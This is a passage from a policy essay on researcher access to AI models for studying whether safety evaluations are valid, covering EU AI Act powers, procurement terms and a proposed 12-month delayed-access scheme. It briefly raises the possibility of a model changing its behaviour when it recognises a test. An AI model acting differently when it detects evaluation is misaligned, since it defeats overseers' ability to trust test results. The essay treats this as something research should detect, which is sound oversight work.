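Legal powers could change this, though the existing ones don't fit research well. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts, who could be academics, to evaluate a model on its behalf. But the Commission can use this power only to check whether a company is following the law or to investigate serious risks. A law written for research would have to let academics study the tests themselves, including tests of models that nobody suspects of being dangerous.

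Funders and governments have some influence over access without a new law. A government that buys AI services could require the seller to keep old versions available to researchers, and when a safety institute negotiates access to a model, it could ask for permission to share its test records. Both would be easier to obtain before signing a contract.

### Does this research need unreleased models?

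Most research on whether evaluations are valid doesn't require access to a model before its release. Usage data exists only after people have started using a model. Researchers can study scores from repeated runs, leaked questions and elicitation on any model that stays available.

Researchers can study even pre-deployment testing after a model's release. To find out whether a one-week test missed something, they need the exact model version that the evaluators had, the evaluators' records, and enough time to repeat the test properly. Research on when a behaviour first appears in training requires checkpoints, but the developer can save those and share them later.

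*Model access for third-parties* argues for faster access and calls it a top priority that safety groups outside the companies have the same models as the companies' own staff. Its main reason is that these groups could then use the best AI for safety research. That is a good reason to want the newest models, but it is separate from what a validity study needs.

Delayed access would make some security problems easier to solve. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a helpful-only version of a year-old closed model may give criminals little that they can't already download. This would have to be checked for each danger, particularly in biology, where an average gap is a poor guide to what one model can do. An old model may also contain design secrets that its successors still use, so fine-tuning and work on internals would need a controlled environment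 even then.

A company could agree in advance to store the tested versions, the main checkpoints and the question-level results at each release, and to open them to approved researchers after 12 months. Outside evaluators would add their own records.

If researchers have to wait a year for access, a flawed test may influence several more releases before anyone finds the flaw. Their findings may also be out of date. If they learn that a year-old model did not change its behaviour when it recognised a test, its successor still might, so someone would have to repeat the study on the newer model. Researchers should therefore get faster access when a current decision depends on a test that nobody has checked. They could develop the study on the previous model, then ask a government institute or an independent evaluator to run it on the new one.
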